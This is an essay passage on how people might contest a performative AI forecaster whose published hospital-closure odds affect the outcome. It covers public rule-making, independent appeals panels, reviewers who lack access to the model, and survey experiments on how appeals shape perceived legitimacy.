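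The best reply is to let the public choose the rules in advance. Abiri proposes that a public body openly adopt rules for AI systems with large effects, publish its reasons and revise the rules periodically. For private companies, he suggests industry codes supervised by a regulator, municipal bodies or professional orders. For instance, a state health regulator could hold hearings and then require the forecaster to publish a conditional forecast whenever more than one figure would come true if published. In the United States, regulating forecasters directly raises a free-speech objection, so such a rule might have to restrict which forecasts lenders can use instead.

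The panel could then check whether the company had followed the public's rule. Without such a rule, the panel may have only the company's own policy to apply. The invented company's policy was to publish the self-consistent figure closest to its own estimate. If the nurses had left for other jobs and the 60% had been sound, a panel applying that policy would have had to approve 95%.

A forecaster that stays silent until somebody authorises it to speak still affects the outcome. According to the company's record, the hospital had a 60% chance of closing if nobody published a forecast, and a 10% chance if the company published 10%. Staying silent would therefore leave the risk 50 percentage points higher than publishing that forecast would. The town hasn't authorised silence either, so the lack of permission is a better argument for settling the rules early than for suppressing forecasts.

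Still, staying silent differs from publishing a forecast because it leaves lenders and nurses to act on their own information. If every silence were an exercise of power, any accountant with private doubts about the hospital would owe the town an explanation. A forecaster needs to justify its silence mainly when people have come to rely on it, for example because it publishes a figure for every other hospital in the state.

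### Decisions for a whole town

Suppose that in March the panel upholds a hospital's complaint that a high figure needlessly frightened its lenders. In May it upholds a nurse's complaint that she stayed at another hospital until it closed because its figure was low. Both rulings could be right, but together they give the forecaster a reason to stop publishing. The region could then lose its warnings without anyone having decided that it would be better off without them. Everyone who would bear the risks should have a say in whether the warnings stop, not only the people who happened to complain.

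People do use individual appeals to raise such general questions. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) examines how people contest a platform's decisions about posts. Participants disputed the decisions, but they also objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer who can only restore a post can do little about these broader objections. An audit could show that the forecaster usually chooses the gloomier of two figures, but it couldn't settle whether the town should accept that policy.

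A better reply is to let complaints lead to changes in the rules. Abiri recommends letting people petition for amendments and requiring the rule-makers to respond and to publish how appeals have changed the rules. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects’ Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that people subject to public AI systems wanted help understanding and contesting decisions, and they call for ways to organise collective as well as individual action. The town could, for example, ask a randomly chosen group of residents to hear from the hospital, its staff and its lenders and then recommend a rule.

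But the rule also affects the town's lenders. They bear much of the financial risk, so residents might well vote for the lower figure whenever either of two would come true if published. If lenders suspected that the town had chosen the rule to keep their money in place, they might stop trusting the forecasts, and publishing 10% would no longer persuade them to renew. Lenders therefore need a say in the rule too, which is a reason to make it at the level of a state or an industry.

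### Reviewers who can't judge the forecast

A panel has little value if it repeats the forecaster's mistakes. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, ask whether a review by an algorithm would simply produce the same decision again. Suppose an independent reviewer would catch 80% of a forecaster's errors, but the panel relies on the same language model as the forecaster and so can't detect 70% of those errors. If it catches 80% of the rest, it finds only 24% of all the errors. Yet the panel's agreement with the forecaster would look like independent confirmation to the hospital.

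Human reviewers may be unable to understand how a forecast was made. In 2017, teachers in Houston persuaded a federal court that they had no meaningful way to challenge scores from software that the school district used in dismissals. The company behind the software treated its code and methods as trade secrets. A review panel without access to them could not have checked the scores either.

However, a reviewer doesn't have to understand the whole system. Anyone can read a nurse's retirement letter, for example. When a forecast of either 95% or 10% would come true, the choice between them is mainly about whose interests should count, and a retired bus driver can judge the company's reasons as well as an engineer can. The hardest question is whether the lenders would react as the company predicts. If the panel can't judge that, it can't tell whether the company had a choice between the two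 forecasts.

Assigning the burden of proof could settle such cases. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* reports an argument that the operator of an AI system should have to show that the system's decision was fair, rather than the challenger having to show that it was unfair. Under that rule, a forecaster that couldn't defend its prediction about the lenders would have to publish a conditional forecast, which doesn't depend on that prediction.

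The panel also needs to be independent of the company. Abiri says that a company shouldn't control which cases reviewers can hear and that reviewers need guaranteed access to the records. He cites critics who say that the Oversight Board has made Meta more transparent, but that its dependence on the company limits its access to data and its power to ensure that Meta follows its advice.

### How appeals affect people's judgements

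An appeals process could be good without people recognizing it, and several experiments have tested whether they do. In 2020, Vaccaro and colleagues ran a large online experiment on different ways to appeal a platform's decision about a post. They were surprised to find that none of the designs made people see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than a system with no appeal, or made them feel more in control.

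Yurrita, Draws and colleagues got a more favourable result in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). They told 267 people about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had rejected a loan for a house or a holiday. The 24 versions of the story varied the purpose of the loan, whether the bank explained its decision, whether a human oversaw it, and whether and how Kim could contest it. A right to contest clearly made people rate the process as fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did.

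Even so, participants didn't think Kim had much of a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for voice was −1.84 without a right to contest and −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on its form. Ratings improved most on whether Kim could get the decision corrected, which is close to asking whether an appeal existed. The studies' results may also differ because participants in the earlier one wrote appeals, while those in the later one only read that Kim could.

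In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) ran nine surveys of Americans, with 384 to 538 respondents in each. Every respondent read 20 to 30 short descriptions of decisions, on topics such as job applications, insurance claims and song recommendations, and rated how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate, from −100 to 100.

| Decision described | Average rating without an appeal | Average rating with an appeal |
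|---|---|---|
| Good outcome for the person | 33 | 36 |
| Bad outcome for the person | −4 | 18 |
| Based partly on the day of the week | −22 | −13 |
| Based partly on race | −34 | −32 |

Offering an appeal made bad outcomes 22 points more acceptable, but it made little or no difference when the outcome was good or the decision used race. The 22-point gain may be overstated because it comes from comparing separate surveys. Within one survey that covered both good and bad outcomes, offering an appeal scored about 8 points higher than only telling people that a computer had decided.

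Independent audits had no consistent effect, scoring 3 points lower than a simple notice in one survey and 3 points higher in another. A forecaster that wants to look legitimate therefore has more reason to offer appeals than audits, even though audits are better at finding errors that affect many hospitals.

Participants in the last two studies judged imaginary decisions about other people, and none of the three studies tested a public forecast or questioned people in the position of the nurses and shopkeepers. People with something real at stake may be harder to satisfy. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are) studied users who had lost posts or whole accounts, and found loopholes in the appeals that left room for discrimination and fraud.

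### Accepted without being justified

Even a large and reliable effect in these experiments wouldn't show that letting people challenge power justifies it. Martin and Waldman say that they measure perceptions and aren't defending the use of algorithms to make decisions about people.

People may like a procedure for reasons that have little to do with justice. They usually prefer human reviewers to algorithmic ones, and Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggest in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that this is because people want to control the process to get a better result, and humans seem easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human review. A hospital might similarly favour a panel that it expects to influence, which would give the nurses a reason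 to object.

Acceptance can also increase when people gain no power to change a decision. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay 2026) describes an experiment in which 181 people explored a display of other people's experiences and predicted support for policies. Doing so made decisions seem more legitimate to them, even though every participant saw decisions they disagreed with. That may be reasonable, since learning why others want something can be a good reason to accept it. Another study that Abiri cites is more troubling, because it found that Chinese respondents considered policies, even online censorship, more legitimate when they took a legal form, despite the lack of guaranteed rights or independent courts.

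Conversely, a hospital that loses a fair appeal may keep insisting that the forecaster cheated, but its anger doesn't make the forecast unjustified. Acceptance still has practical value, because people who trust a panel are more likely to bring it evidence and respect its rulings. An auditor could test whether the panel deserves that trust by sending it a sample of complaints about known errors and counting how many it corrects.

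Acceptance is also riskier for a performative forecaster than for a bank or a social network. Suppose only two of the hospital's six lenders follow the forecasts at first, too few to close it by leaving. The company then sets up a respected appeals panel, which leads the other four to begin trusting the forecasts too. The next forecast of 95% could close the hospital, so the panel would have increased the power it was supposed to justify.
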